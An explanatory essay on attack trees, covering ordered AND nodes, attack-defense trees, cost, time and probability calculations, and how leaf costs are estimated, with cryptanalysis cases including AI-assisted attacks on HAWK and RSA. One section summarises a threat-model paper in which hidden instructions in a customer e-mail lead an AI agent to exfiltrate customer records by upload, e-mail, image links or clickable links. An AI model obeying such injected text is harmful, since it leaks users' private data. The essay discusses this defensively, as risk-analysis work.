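Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues (2015), in *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction*, gave the first full mathematical treatment of an ordered AND node, whose children must happen from left to right. In their example, an attacker wants full control of a file server. On one route, the attacker plants a list of trusted computers on the server, uses that trust to run commands as an ordinary user, and then exploits a flaw to gain full control. Each step depends on the one before. The other route exploits two flaws in the login system, in either order.

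Each attack is now a small graph instead of a multiset, and every step is an arrow in that graph. Ordered steps follow one another, and unordered steps run side by side. The order affects how long an attack takes, because a gang can do unordered steps simultaneously but has to wait for ordered ones. Some authors assume that every AND node is ordered, so it is worth checking which convention someone else's tree follows.

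Attack trees also leave out the defender. In the attack-defense trees of Kordy and colleagues, any attack node can have a defense as a child, that defense can have an attack against it as a child, and so on. In their example, a data center protects its computers with passwords. Attackers guess ordinary words, so the company requires complicated passwords. Employees then write these down or reuse them elsewhere, which gives attackers two new ways in.

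The customer database tree has a similar history. Disk encryption is a defense against burglary, and decrypting the disk is an attack on that defense. The second login factor likewise protects against stolen passwords. In an attack-defense tree, route C would appear as a burglary, with "encrypt the disks" below it and "decrypt a stolen disk" below that. This layout shows why the second step exists and what would happen if the company stopped encrypting its disks. It also helps a company decide whether it still needs an expensive defense from years ago, but it makes the tree larger.

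### What counts as reaching the root

All of these formal meanings are built from the leaves and the way they combine. The text at the root has no effect. If someone relabeled the customer database tree "open the safe", it would stand for exactly the same three attacks. In *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* (2019), Mantel and Probst point out this gap and ask when an attack has achieved its goal. They find three choices that analysts usually leave open:

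- Purity: may other actions happen between the steps of the attack? An attacker may learn a password, for example, only for the company to change it before the attacker logs in.
- Persistence: is it enough to reach the goal at some moment, or must it last? A thief might have the database for an hour before the police seize the laptop.
- Causality: must the attack bring about the goal? An employee could take a bribe and do nothing, while a colleague sends the attacker the database by mistake.

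Their example of a bank robbery shows how the answers can matter. Eva enters a bank, draws a pistol, takes a million dollars and leaves. In another version, she enters and leaves, draws the pistol outside and puts it away, then goes back in, applies for a loan, takes the million and leaves. The four actions of the robbery still occur in order, so if other actions may come between them, the loan counts as a successful robbery.

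Mantel and Probst examined five published methods for generating trees or helping analysts refine them. They found that the methods treated purity in two ways, and it was surprisingly difficult to tell from the papers which definition of success each method used. For a tree drawn by hand, a sentence at the root is probably enough to define success. "Has a readable copy of the customer database outside the company" is clearer than "gets the database", and it rules out a stolen disk that nobody can decrypt.

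### An AI agent with access to customer records

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) applies attack trees to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on their own. Its case study is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In the hypothetical scenario, a developer who runs an online booking service lets the agent answer customers' e-mails, run commands on the developer's computer and query the customer database. The developer gives the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

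The researchers start with the harm at the root and break it down into objectives that the attacker must achieve. Below these come general techniques, and below those the specific ways to use each technique on this system. They take the techniques from public catalogues and use a data flow diagram to find where each could apply. In one tree, a malicious customer wants other customers' records. In simplified form, it looks like this:

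- Customer records leave the system (AND)
  - Manipulate the agent: hide instructions in an e-mail to customer support
  - Get the data out (OR)
    - Have the agent upload it with a command
    - Have the agent e-mail it
    - Have the agent put it in the web address of an image, which Telegram loads automatically
    - Have the agent put it in a link, which the developer then clicks

The first objective relies on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Existing defenses make this less likely to work but can't rule it out, and this agent has to read customers' e-mails to do its job. The attacker must achieve both objectives, so the developer can concentrate on preventing the second.

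That means dealing with every alternative under the OR node. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access blocks the upload but not the other three, because the messaging tools run outside the sandbox. The researchers therefore also recommend restricting whom the agent can e-mail and removing suspicious web addresses from its messages.

They use trees of the same shape for accidents. Suppose the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels paid bookings too. In this tree, "unexpected behavior by the model" replaces "manipulate the agent", and the second objective is that the command changes the data. Giving the agent read-only access to the database would prevent the damage. This tree is close to a fault tree, since nobody intends harm.

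The case study shows how to organize an analysis, but its likelihood ratings for each step are expert judgments. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues. They add that when someone discovers a new technique, analysts can see at once which objectives and harms it affects. This makes the tree easier to update, but it doesn't help anyone find new techniques.

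### Letting software find the paths

Building attack trees by hand is slow, and a large network has too many combinations for a person to check. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (Gadyatskaya, Mauw and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to automate this. Someone writes a formal model of the system, a program searches it exhaustively for sequences of actions that reach a bad state, and another program arranges the results as a tree.

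Arranging the results is the hardest part. A flat list of thousands of attacks may be correct but is of little use to a reader. Some early programs built trees but left the nodes between root and leaves unlabeled. Gadyatskaya and colleagues make the tree as small as they can by factoring out shared steps, the reverse of multiplying out brackets. They derive a label for each node from the goals its attacks achieve.

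A related approach is the attack graph, in which each node is a level of access to some part of the network and each link is an attack step from one node to another. *Trial of attack graphs for analysing the cybersecurity of industrial control systems* (Few, 2021), written for Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, describes a trial at an energy company. The contractors took three months to build a graph of part of a control system.

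Software can fill in much of such a graph using data from vulnerability scanners, which look for known flaws, and from tools that monitor network traffic. It rates each step by the skill an attacker would need, then finds the easiest path. In an earlier European project on electricity grids, each graph had more than 500 nodes and 1,000 connections, compared with an average of about 24 nodes in Sonderen's published trees.

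The program can also show which defenses are worth improving. In Few's simplified example, every path to the equipment passes through one firewall and then requires one more difficult step, through either an engineer's workstation or the control software. Securing only one of those two routes achieves little, because the attacker will use the other.

But a program can find only attacks that its model allows. Scanners look for published flaws, so they miss flaws that nobody has reported. On the customer database tree, a program with good network data might find many variations of route A that no person would have time to list. It would not find the bribe or the burglary unless someone had put employees and doors into the model. Some researchers model people and buildings, but they still have to decide which actions to include. Shostack gives the example of pouring liquid nitrogen on a safe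 and hitting it with a hammer. A person might think of that, but a program could find it only if its model included what extreme cold does to metal.

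## Calculating the cheapest and most likely attacks

Instead of marking leaves "possible" or "impossible", an analyst can give each one a cost and work upward in the same way, as Schneier also does with the safe. At an OR node, the attacker can take whichever child is cheapest. At an AND node, the attacker has to pay for all of them. If a node has two children that cost x and y, its own cost is

- min(x, y) at an OR node
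- x + y at an AND node

and the same rules work for any number of children.

With some invented costs (finding realistic ones is a problem of its own), the customer database tree looks like this:

- Get a copy of the customer database (OR): **$17,000**
  - Route A: log in as an administrator (AND): **$17,000**
    - Learn an administrator's password: $2,000
    - Defeat the second login factor: $15,000
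  - Route B: bribe an employee: $30,000
  - Route C: take the data from the office (AND): **$45,000**
    - Break into the office: $5,000
    - Decrypt a stolen disk: $40,000

The figures in bold follow from the others. The root's cost is min($17,000, $30,000, $45,000) = $17,000, so the cheapest attack is to log in as an administrator. The company can also use an attacker profile to see which routes are affordable. Someone with $10,000 can't afford any route, and someone with $40,000 can choose between A and B.

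### Time, skill and probability

Other attributes need other rules. Most of the rules below come from *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022).

| What the analyst wants to know | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | min(x, y) | x + y |
| Shortest time, one step after another | min(x, y) | x + y |
| Shortest time, steps side by side | min(x, y) | max(x, y) |
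| Lowest skill that is enough | min(x, y) | max(x, y) |
| Chance that the best single route works | max(x, y) | x × y |
| Chance that at least one route works if the attacker tries them all | 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) | x × y |

Suppose learning the password takes ten days and defeating the second factor takes five. One person needs 15 days for Route A, but two people working at the same time need ten. The steps of Route C have to happen in order, so their times add up however many people help. A tree with both ordered and unordered AND nodes therefore needs both rules for time, the sum and the maximum. Skill doesn't add up, because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can manage the easier ones too.

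Which of the two probability rules applies depends on whether the attacker can try one route or all of them. Suppose the attacker has a 0.8 chance of learning the password and a 0.5 chance of defeating the second factor, which gives Route A a 0.4 chance of success. Route B, the bribe, has a 0.3 chance. Route C requires both the burglary (0.6) and the decryption (0.1), so its chance is only 0.06. An attacker who can try one route should choose A and will succeed 40% of the time. An attacker who tries all three succeeds with probability 1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.94), or about 0.61. Both results assume that the steps succeed or fail independently and that someone attacks.

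### What a better defense is worth

The company now replaces its login codes with something harder to get around, which raises the cost of defeating the second factor from $15,000 to $60,000. Route A now costs $62,000, but a bribe still costs $30,000, so that becomes the cost at the root. The root cost has risen by only $13,000, although the leaf cost rose by $45,000.

Most of that increase was unnecessary. Route A costs as much as the bribe once the second factor costs $28,000 to defeat, and raising that figure further makes no difference until the company also addresses bribery. Even then, the root cost can't rise above $45,000 unless Route C gets harder too. Better disk encryption would not have changed the original $17,000.

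In Schneier's attack tree for a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the company raised that person's pay enough that a bribe had to be $80,000, the cost of the cheapest such attack would rise only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats.

New weaknesses can have a larger effect than new defenses. If someone discovers a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt the disk for $1,000, the costs of Route C and the root both drop to $6,000, even though the login is no weaker. Schneier recommends recalculating the tree after such a discovery.

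The company might also want to know the least it could spend to block every attack. There is a tempting rule for this. To block an AND node, the company only has to stop one of the children, so it takes the minimum. To block an OR node, it has to stop all of them, so it adds up the costs. Suppose an attacker needs to defeat the second factor and also learn the password, either by tricking the administrator or by guessing. Stopping tricks costs $3,000, stopping guesses costs $4,000, and making the second factor unbeatable costs $5,000. The rule gives

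min($3,000 + $4,000, $5,000) = $5,000

But the analyst could equally well draw the tree as two separate attacks, "trick and second factor" or "guess and second factor". Now the rule gives

min($3,000, $5,000) + min($4,000, $5,000) = $7,000

Both calculations cover the same attacks, so they should give the same answer. That answer is $5,000, because a better second factor stops both attacks at once. The company misses this in the second calculation because it chooses a defense for each attack separately.

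Mauw and Oostdijk, who use defense costs as their example of a rule that fails, worked out when a rule is safe. The AND operation has to distribute over the OR operation, as multiplication distributes over addition in ordinary algebra. Attack costs pass the test, because

x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

and an attacker who has to pay x anyway should still take the cheaper of y and z. If a rule passes, all equivalent trees give the same result. According to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), most research on calculating over attack trees follows this approach.

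### Combining attributes

Schneier also suggests looking for the cheapest low-risk attack, the best low-skill attack or the most likely legal attack. To find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, the analyst removes every leaf that needs such equipment and then calculates costs as usual. If defeating the second factor and decrypting the disk both need special equipment in the customer database tree, the only attack left is the $30,000 bribe.

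Calculating the attributes separately and combining the results would be a mistake. The tree contains an attack that costs $17,000 and one that needs no special equipment, but they are different attacks.

Removing nodes can also give wrong results. If the analyst wants all attacks that cost between $10,000 and $20,000, a program that deletes every node outside this range will delete "learn an administrator's password", which costs $2,000. This leaves Route A incomplete, although its total cost of $17,000 is within the range. Mauw and Oostdijk show that filtering is safe if two conditions hold. Whenever an AND node passes the filter, all its children must pass too, and whenever an OR node passes, at least one child must. The filters "costs at most $20,000" and "needs no special equipment" both meet these conditions.

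A filter needs a cutoff, and the analyst may not know the attacker's budget. The alternative is to list every attack that no other attack beats on both counts, which is called the Pareto front. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, use the example of a factory. An attacker can stop production with a cyberattack, or by forcing a way in and planting a bomb that destroys the production robot. Of the eight possible combinations of steps, including doing nothing, four are worth considering:

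| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | $0 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 |
| Cyberattack and forced entry | 3 | $210,000 |
| Forced entry and bomb | 5 | $310,000 |

An attacker with a budget of 4 can therefore do at most $210,000 of damage.

Damage is harder to calculate than cost because an attack can do harm without reaching the root. Thieves who blow up a cash machine and fail to get the money have still destroyed the machine. Discarding options early because they look bad is also risky. Planting the bomb costs 3 and does no damage without the forced entry, so it looks worse than doing nothing, but the most damaging attack needs it. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga solve this by recording whether each partial attack has reached its node, along with the attack's cost and damage. The program keeps those that have, because they may be useful higher up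 the tree.

The problem resembles packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. It is NP-complete even if no node has more than one parent, so no known method is fast in every case. In the researchers' experiments, though, the new method cut the calculation time from hours to less than a tenth of a second.

Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, use Pareto fronts to compare the attacker's and defender's costs. For each possible defense budget, they calculate how expensive the defender can make the cheapest remaining attack. They tested their programs on random trees with up to 325 nodes.

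### One action that serves two purposes

The cost rules treat every leaf as a separate purchase. If the same action, costing $10, appears in both branches under an AND node, the rules give $10 + $10 = $20, although the attacker has to pay only once.

The error can also hide the best attack. In an example from Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, an intruder has to get through a turnstile and then a locked door to reach an office. A forged badge, which costs $100, opens both. The intruder could also distract the guard at the turnstile for $30, and follow an employee through the door for $80. The simple rules give

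min($30, $100) + min($100, $80) = $110

which is the cost of distracting the guard and following the employee. Forging one badge and using it twice costs only $100. The calculation misses this because the badge is a poor choice for the turnstile alone and a poor choice for the door alone.

However, $110 would be correct if each badge worked only once. A tree with "forge badge" in two places could mean one reused badge or two separate ones, so the analyst has to specify which. Wideł (2019), in *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees*, gives the example of stealing a bank customer's username and password. The attacker could collect both with one fake website or run a separate scam for each. On the customer database tree, a fake login page might capture both the password and the code, and Route A would then cost less than the sum of its two leaves.

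Some attributes don't have this problem. If the badge takes four days to forge, the rule for steps done side by side still gives the right time, because max(4, 4) is 4. The same is true of skill.

A program can get costs right by listing every minimal attack and adding up its steps, but there may be far too many attacks to list. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga use a binary decision diagram instead. The program takes the leaves one at a time and follows both the case where the attacker does that step and the case where he doesn't. Forging a badge gets the intruder past both obstacles for $100. Without a forged badge, the intruder has to distract the guard and follow the employee, for $110. Each leaf appears at most once on any path through the diagram, so the program can't count its cost twice.

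When different lines lead to the same remaining problem, the program merges them, which often keeps the diagram small. In the worst case, the diagram still grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Finding the smallest successful attack on a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is always fast for this problem either. If the tree has no shared steps, the simple rules are enough, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

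### Steps that succeed or fail together

Shared steps also distort probabilities. Suppose an attacker can get some data either with a key to the server room or with a password, and the same employee would have to supply either one. The employee agrees with probability 0.5, and after that both routes are certain to work. Each route then has a chance of 0.5, and the rule for independent routes gives

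1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5) = 0.75

The true chance is 0.5, because an employee who refuses blocks both routes. The general formula for an OR node is x + y minus the probability that both routes work. That probability would be 0.25 if the routes were independent, but here it is 0.5.

Ignoring the connection overstates the attacker's chance of success at an OR node but understates it at an AND node. If the attacker needs both the key and the password, multiplying gives 0.25, but the true chance is again 0.5.

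An analyst who notices the shared step can give it its own leaf and use a method that counts it once. Often, though, the tree doesn't show the connection. Suppose half of all administrators are careless and half are careful. Any given trick works on a careless one with probability 0.9 and on a careful one with probability 0.1, so on average it works half the time. If an attack needs two such tricks to work on the same administrator, multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the true chance is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², which is 0.41. With five tricks, multiplying gives 0.03, while the true chance is about 0.30, nearly ten times as high. The error comes from multiplying the averages, since the tree and the estimate for each leaf are correct.

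Researchers still usually assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, which Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga call standard. When they add probabilities to their cost and damage calculations, they also assume that the attacker pays for all the steps in advance and tries each one only once. Their method for trees with shared steps doesn't extend to steps that can fail, and they left that combination as an open problem.

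### What an attack is worth to the attacker

An attacker who wants to make money cares about cost, the chance of success, the possible gain and the penalty for getting caught, all at once. In 2008, Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, showed how to calculate the best result such an attacker can expect. Each leaf has a cost, a probability p of success, and two expected penalties, one if the step succeeds and one if it fails. Together these give the expected expenses of trying the step:

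expenses = cost + p × (penalty after success) + (1 − p) × (penalty after failure)

For any set of steps that could reach the root,

expected outcome = (chance of reaching the root) × (gain) − (total expenses)

The attacker picks the set with the highest outcome, or stays at home if every outcome is negative.

In one example, the attacker needs step C and either A or B. Each step costs 1,100 and succeeds with probability 0.8, and reaching the root is worth 10,000. An attacker who tries A and C succeeds with probability 0.64, for an expected profit of 6,400 − 2,200 = 4,200. Trying B as well raises the probability of success to 0.768 and the total cost to 3,300, for an expected profit of 4,380. The attacker can therefore expect to earn more by trying both A and B, even though either would be enough.

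Older methods missed this because they picked a single child at each OR node. Jürgenson and Willemson compared one such method with theirs on 500 random trees, and the two found the same best attack in only 17.4% of them. Real trees may differ from random ones, but a method that allows only one child per OR node can never overestimate the attacker's outcome and often underestimates it.

The exact calculation is slow because a program can't settle each OR node separately. Whether B is worth trying depends on C, in another part of the tree. If C's chance is 0.8, adding B brings in an extra 1,280 on average, which is more than its cost of 1,100. If C's chance were only 0.6, B would bring in 960 and the attacker should leave it out. In the worst case, a program has to consider every combination of leaves. Each additional leaf doubles the number of combinations, so there are about a million for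 20 leaves and a billion for 30. Some shortcuts help. For example, the program can skip combinations that include some children of an AND node but not the others, because those attempts would be wasted. Even so, the 2008 version was not practical for trees with many more than 20 leaves.

This model also has the attacker try every chosen step regardless of how the others turn out. *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations* (Jürgenson and Willemson, 2009) instead has the attacker take the steps in order and skip any that have become pointless. In the example above, an attacker can start with C, give up if it fails, and otherwise try A, then B only if A fails. The chance of success is still 0.768, but the expected expenses drop from 3,300 to 2,156, so the expected outcome rises to 5,524. However, the program has to find the best order as well as the best set of steps, which takes even more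 computation.

### Larger trees

In 2010, a faster program raised the limit for exact results to about 30 leaves (Jürgenson and Willemson, *On Fast and Approximate Attack Tree Computations*). The program's running time still grew by about 71% with each extra leaf, so adding ten leaves made it take roughly 200 times as long.

For larger trees, they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of steps that reach the root, combines them in pairs, makes a few random changes and keeps the best results for the next round. On trees with fewer than 30 leaves, where they could check the answer, it found the optimum 89% of the time and took about two seconds at most. Trees with 70 or 80 leaves took a minute or two.

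A search of this kind can miss the best attack, so its result is a lower bound on the most an attacker can expect to gain. If that bound is positive, at least one attack is profitable. A company that wants to show that no attack on the tree is profitable needs an upper bound, and Jürgenson and Willemson had no efficient way to calculate one.

Analysts can find an upper bound on an attacker's profit by assuming that the attack is easier than it really is. *Genetic Approximations for the Failure-Free Security Games* (Lenin, Willemson and Charnamord, 2015) uses a model in which the attacker can repeat a failed step as often as necessary. A step that works half the time then takes two attempts on average, and failure never stops the attack. An attack that is unprofitable under these conditions is also unprofitable under stricter ones.

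Finding the best attack in this model is still NP-complete, so Lenin and colleagues also used genetic algorithms. Extrapolating from their running times, they estimated that in two hours one version could handle a tree with 800 leaves and another could handle one with 26,000. The older program would have needed more than 900 hours for 800 leaves. The true optimum of the generous model is an upper bound on what a real attacker can achieve, but a genetic search may stop short of that optimum, so its result may not be an upper bound.

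## Estimating what an attack costs

A program can find the cheapest attack in a tree with hundreds of leaves, but someone first has to estimate the cost of each leaf. Schneier expected analysts to research these figures for each system and to keep updating them, because attacks get easier over time and information about them improves.

### What a leaf cost includes

On the customer database tree, defeating the second login factor costs $15,000. An analyst might arrive at that figure by assuming 100 hours of skilled work at $80 an hour, $1,000 worth of equipment, and a 2% chance of a prison sentence that the attacker would pay $300,000 to avoid (all invented numbers):

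100 × $80 + $1,000 + 0.02 × $300,000 = $15,000

The estimated cost of an attack should include the risk of prison even if the attacker never pays anything for it. That risk becomes a real expense when the attacker hires help. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a book about securing Linux servers, rates burglary as expensive because a burglar will demand a lot of money for risking jail. Bribing a technician at an internet provider is also expensive, because even a corruptible technician worries about losing the job and getting a criminal record. Some methods, such as Jürgenson and Willemson's, count penalties separately, so an analyst using one of them has to leave the risk out of the leaf cost to avoid counting it twice.

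The same step can cost another attacker much less. A gang in a country that doesn't extradite its hackers can ignore the risk of prison, so defeating the second factor costs it $9,000 and Route A costs $11,000 instead of $17,000. A skilled attacker who works alone doesn't pay wages, and O'Reilly suggests estimating such a person's time instead of money. Time is worth recording for other attackers too, because someone who needs the data this week can't use a route that takes six months.

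Attackers pay some costs only once. If a gang spends $50,000 developing a tool that defeats the second factor and uses it on 100 companies, the tool costs $500 per victim. A company that enters the full $50,000 on its own tree will overestimate what an attack costs a gang that already has the tool.

### Where the figures come from

The most direct way to find the cost of a step is to try it. A company can hire someone to break into its office and record the hours and equipment it takes. If the break-in succeeds, an equally skilled burglar could presumably do it for no more. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because someone more skilled or more patient might have got in.

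The analyst can look up market prices for computing time, equipment and legal labor. Incident records describe what real attackers did and sometimes how long it took them, but only for attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Remembered news stories are a worse source. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes two US newspapers that ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. When people estimated how common various causes of death were, their mistakes resembled the newspapers' bias.

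Good records can correct experts' overconfidence. The engineers who built the Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976, were certain they had solved the problems that came up during construction. Yet about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, and engineers did not usually calculate a probability of failure for new dams.

For many leaves, such as the price of bribing a particular employee, analysts can rely only on expert judgment. These estimates are hard to check afterward because bribes are usually kept secret. In cryptography, though, researchers have published forecasts of how much work it would take to break a system, and other researchers have later broken it and reported the work it took.

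### The 1977 estimate for RSA-129

RSA encryption depends on the fact that it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to factor the product. In 1977, *Scientific American* published a challenge from RSA's inventors, who offered $100 to anyone who could read a message they had encrypted with a 129-digit number. One of them, Ronald Rivest, estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years on a machine that could do a billion of the necessary multiplications per second.

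In April 1994, after about eight months of work, a team with some 600 volunteers and more than 1,600 machines factored the 129-digit number. Atkins, Graff and colleagues, in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, describe the project and try to work out why the estimate had been so far off. (The title is the secret message.)

The reason was better factoring methods, not faster hardware. Rivest had assumed a machine so fast that it was still barely conceivable in 1994. On that machine, one newer method would probably have taken about two months, and the method the volunteers used could have taken less than a day. Rivest doesn't recall how he got his estimate, and he may have miscounted the zeros. The fastest well-understood method of 1977 would have needed about 4 quadrillion years, a tenth of the published figure. But a tenfold error is tiny compared with the gain from better methods,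 which cut the time from 4 quadrillion years to two months, a factor of 24 quadrillion.

Forecasts were much more accurate while the method stayed the same. The researchers measured work in mips-years. One mips-year is the work done in a year by a computer that executes a million instructions per second. With the volunteers' method, a 116-digit number had taken about 400 mips-years. Extrapolation gave 950 for a 120-digit number, which took about 825. The same formula gave 4,200 for the 129-digit number, which took between 4,000 and 6,000.

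Atkins and colleagues thought an organization could break the 512-bit RSA keys then in common use (about 155 digits) for a few million dollars. But they advised against firm predictions because a newer method was already becoming competitive. Shostack notes in *Moore's Law is a Factor in This* that by 2009 one person with one computer had factored the 512-bit key that protected a pocket calculator's software. Faster computers and the newer method both contributed.

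### The price of a SHA-1 collision

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and digital signatures usually cover the fingerprint instead of the whole file. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Someone who can produce a collision might get a signature on a harmless contract and attach it to a fraudulent one.

*When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, published by Schneier in 2012, presents Jesse Walker of Intel's forecast of what it would cost to attack SHA-1, a widely used hash function. The best attack needed about 2⁶⁰ SHA-1 operations. Walker assumed that each operation took 2¹⁴ processor cycles, for a total of 2⁷⁴ cycles. A server could do 2⁶¹ cycles a year, so the attack would take 2¹³ server-years, or about 8,000. At Amazon's rental price of roughly $350 per server per year, it would cost about $2.77 million. Walker expected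 computing power to double every 18 months at the same price. The attack would therefore cost $173,000 by 2018, which organized criminals could afford, and $43,000 by 2021, which a university research project could afford.

In 2017, researchers using Google's data centers produced the first collision. The table compares the forecast with estimates by people who worked on the attacks. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 are interpolated from Walker's figures.

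| Year | Walker's forecast | Estimate from work on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 |
| 2017 | about $275,000 | $110,000 to $560,000, for the larger of two phases |
| 2020 | about $69,000 | $11,000 |

The range for 2017 comes from the price of renting computers. An attacker willing to wait for cheap spare capacity could have paid about $110,000, while the list price was about $560,000. Schneier (2017), in *SHA-1 Collision Found*, called the 2012 forecast "pretty accurate".

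Walker's forecast was accurate partly by luck. Readers of Schneier's blog soon pointed out that a SHA-1 operation takes closer to 2⁸ cycles than 2¹⁴, which made Walker's figure about 64 times too high. Another reader noticed that the server Amazon rented out at that price was only about a tenth as powerful as the one in the calculation. The real attack took the equivalent of 2⁶³ operations instead of 2⁶⁰, eight times as many. These last two errors together made the forecast about 80 times too low, which nearly canceled the first.

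Walker had based the forecast on ordinary processors and warned that graphics processors (GPUs) could make the attack cheaper. They did, which explains the low estimate in 2015. The 2020 figure comes from the cryptographers Leurent and Peyrin, who had also improved the method. Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020) reports their estimate of $45,000 for a more dangerous attack, in which the attacker can choose how each of the two files begins.

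All these amounts cover only computing time. The 2017 team also had to invent new techniques and write software that could run across several data centers. An attacker starting from scratch would have had to pay for that work too, but one who could build on the published results would have paid for much less of it.

### Breaking codes with AI in 2026

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge. After it had survived two years of expert review, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The researcher had a background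 in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management. Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition.

For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the new method cut the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* reports that the run took about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, which would cost about $14 at an assumed price of 4 cents per core per hour. An analyst with HAWK-256 on an attack tree would now need two figures for the same leaf, $100,000 for the first attacker to find the method and about $14 for each attacker who uses it afterward. The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break.

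The old estimate was wrong because a better method existed, and cheaper expertise helped to find it. It is hard to tell how much cheaper, because the human reviewers never found this attack, which leaves no human cost to compare. The $100,000 leaves out the researcher's salary and covers only a search that succeeded. An attacker who can't tell in advance which systems have a flaw must also pay for searches that find nothing.

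Checking results can cost more than finding them. Claude also improved an attack on a weakened version of the cipher AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The model found the method in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Criminals can use the same test, so slow checking may hold them back less than it holds back researchers. (How AI changes the cost of other steps, such as tricking an employee, needs separate measurement.)

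Claude also helped to set a factoring record. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry in a database of prime numbers, records that Eric Lu factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on September 3, 2026. The previous record had stood since February 2020. On September 19, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The calculation took about 30 GPU-years over ten days, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

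Renting them at, say, $2 an hour would cost more than $500,000. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used idle GPUs, so the real expense was probably much lower. The mathematics was not new. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unofficial site that tracks factoring records, attributes that month's advances to faster engineering. The savings at this stage came from better use of hardware and, for RSA-896, also from cheaper programming expertise.

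In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them, as Kovacs reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026). An estimate for 1024-bit keys extrapolated from the September records was out of date within two months. The 2048-bit keys that most people should be using remain secure. *Is RSA broken?* calculates that they are about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, but this assumes the existing method, as Rivest's estimate did in 1977.

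### Overconfident experts

Experts can allow for surprises by giving a range instead of a single number, but their ranges are usually too narrow. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it.

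If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent mistakes, this would happen only once in 128 tests. But they all judged the same embankment and may have shared a wrong assumption, so the result is weaker evidence than seven misses on seven different embankments. Other experiments have also found overconfidence. When people give ranges that they are 98% sure of, between 20% and 50% of the true values fall outside, instead of 2%.

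The Reactor Safety Study set its ranges by the same procedure as those experiments. Lewis and colleagues blamed the study's understated uncertainty on a lack of data, poor statistics, and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty between steps of the calculation.

Training reduces overconfidence a little. In one experiment, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 were correct only 73% of the time. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and how to match odds to what they knew. Their answers at odds of 50 to 1 or more were still correct only 83% of the time, but should have been correct at least 98% of the time.

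People and AI models can also be too sure that an attack is impossible. When an Anthropic researcher first asked Claude to improve the known attacks on AES, it replied that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. It found the new method only after the researcher repeatedly told it to look for something original. An analyst who asked Claude for an estimate at the start would have got the wrong answer.

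### What errors do to the cheapest attack

Suppose a tree has three routes that each truly cost $30,000. The analyst's estimate for each is $10,000 too high or $10,000 too low, with equal chance and independently of the others. Each estimate is right on average, but their minimum isn't. It is $40,000 only if all three estimates are too high, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise it is $20,000. On average, the cheapest estimate is therefore

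(7/8) × $20,000 + (1/8) × $40,000 = $22,500

which is $7,500 too low. With ten such routes the average would be about $20,020, because at least one estimate is almost certain to be too low. AND nodes do not have this problem, because errors that average out to zero still do so when the analyst adds the costs.

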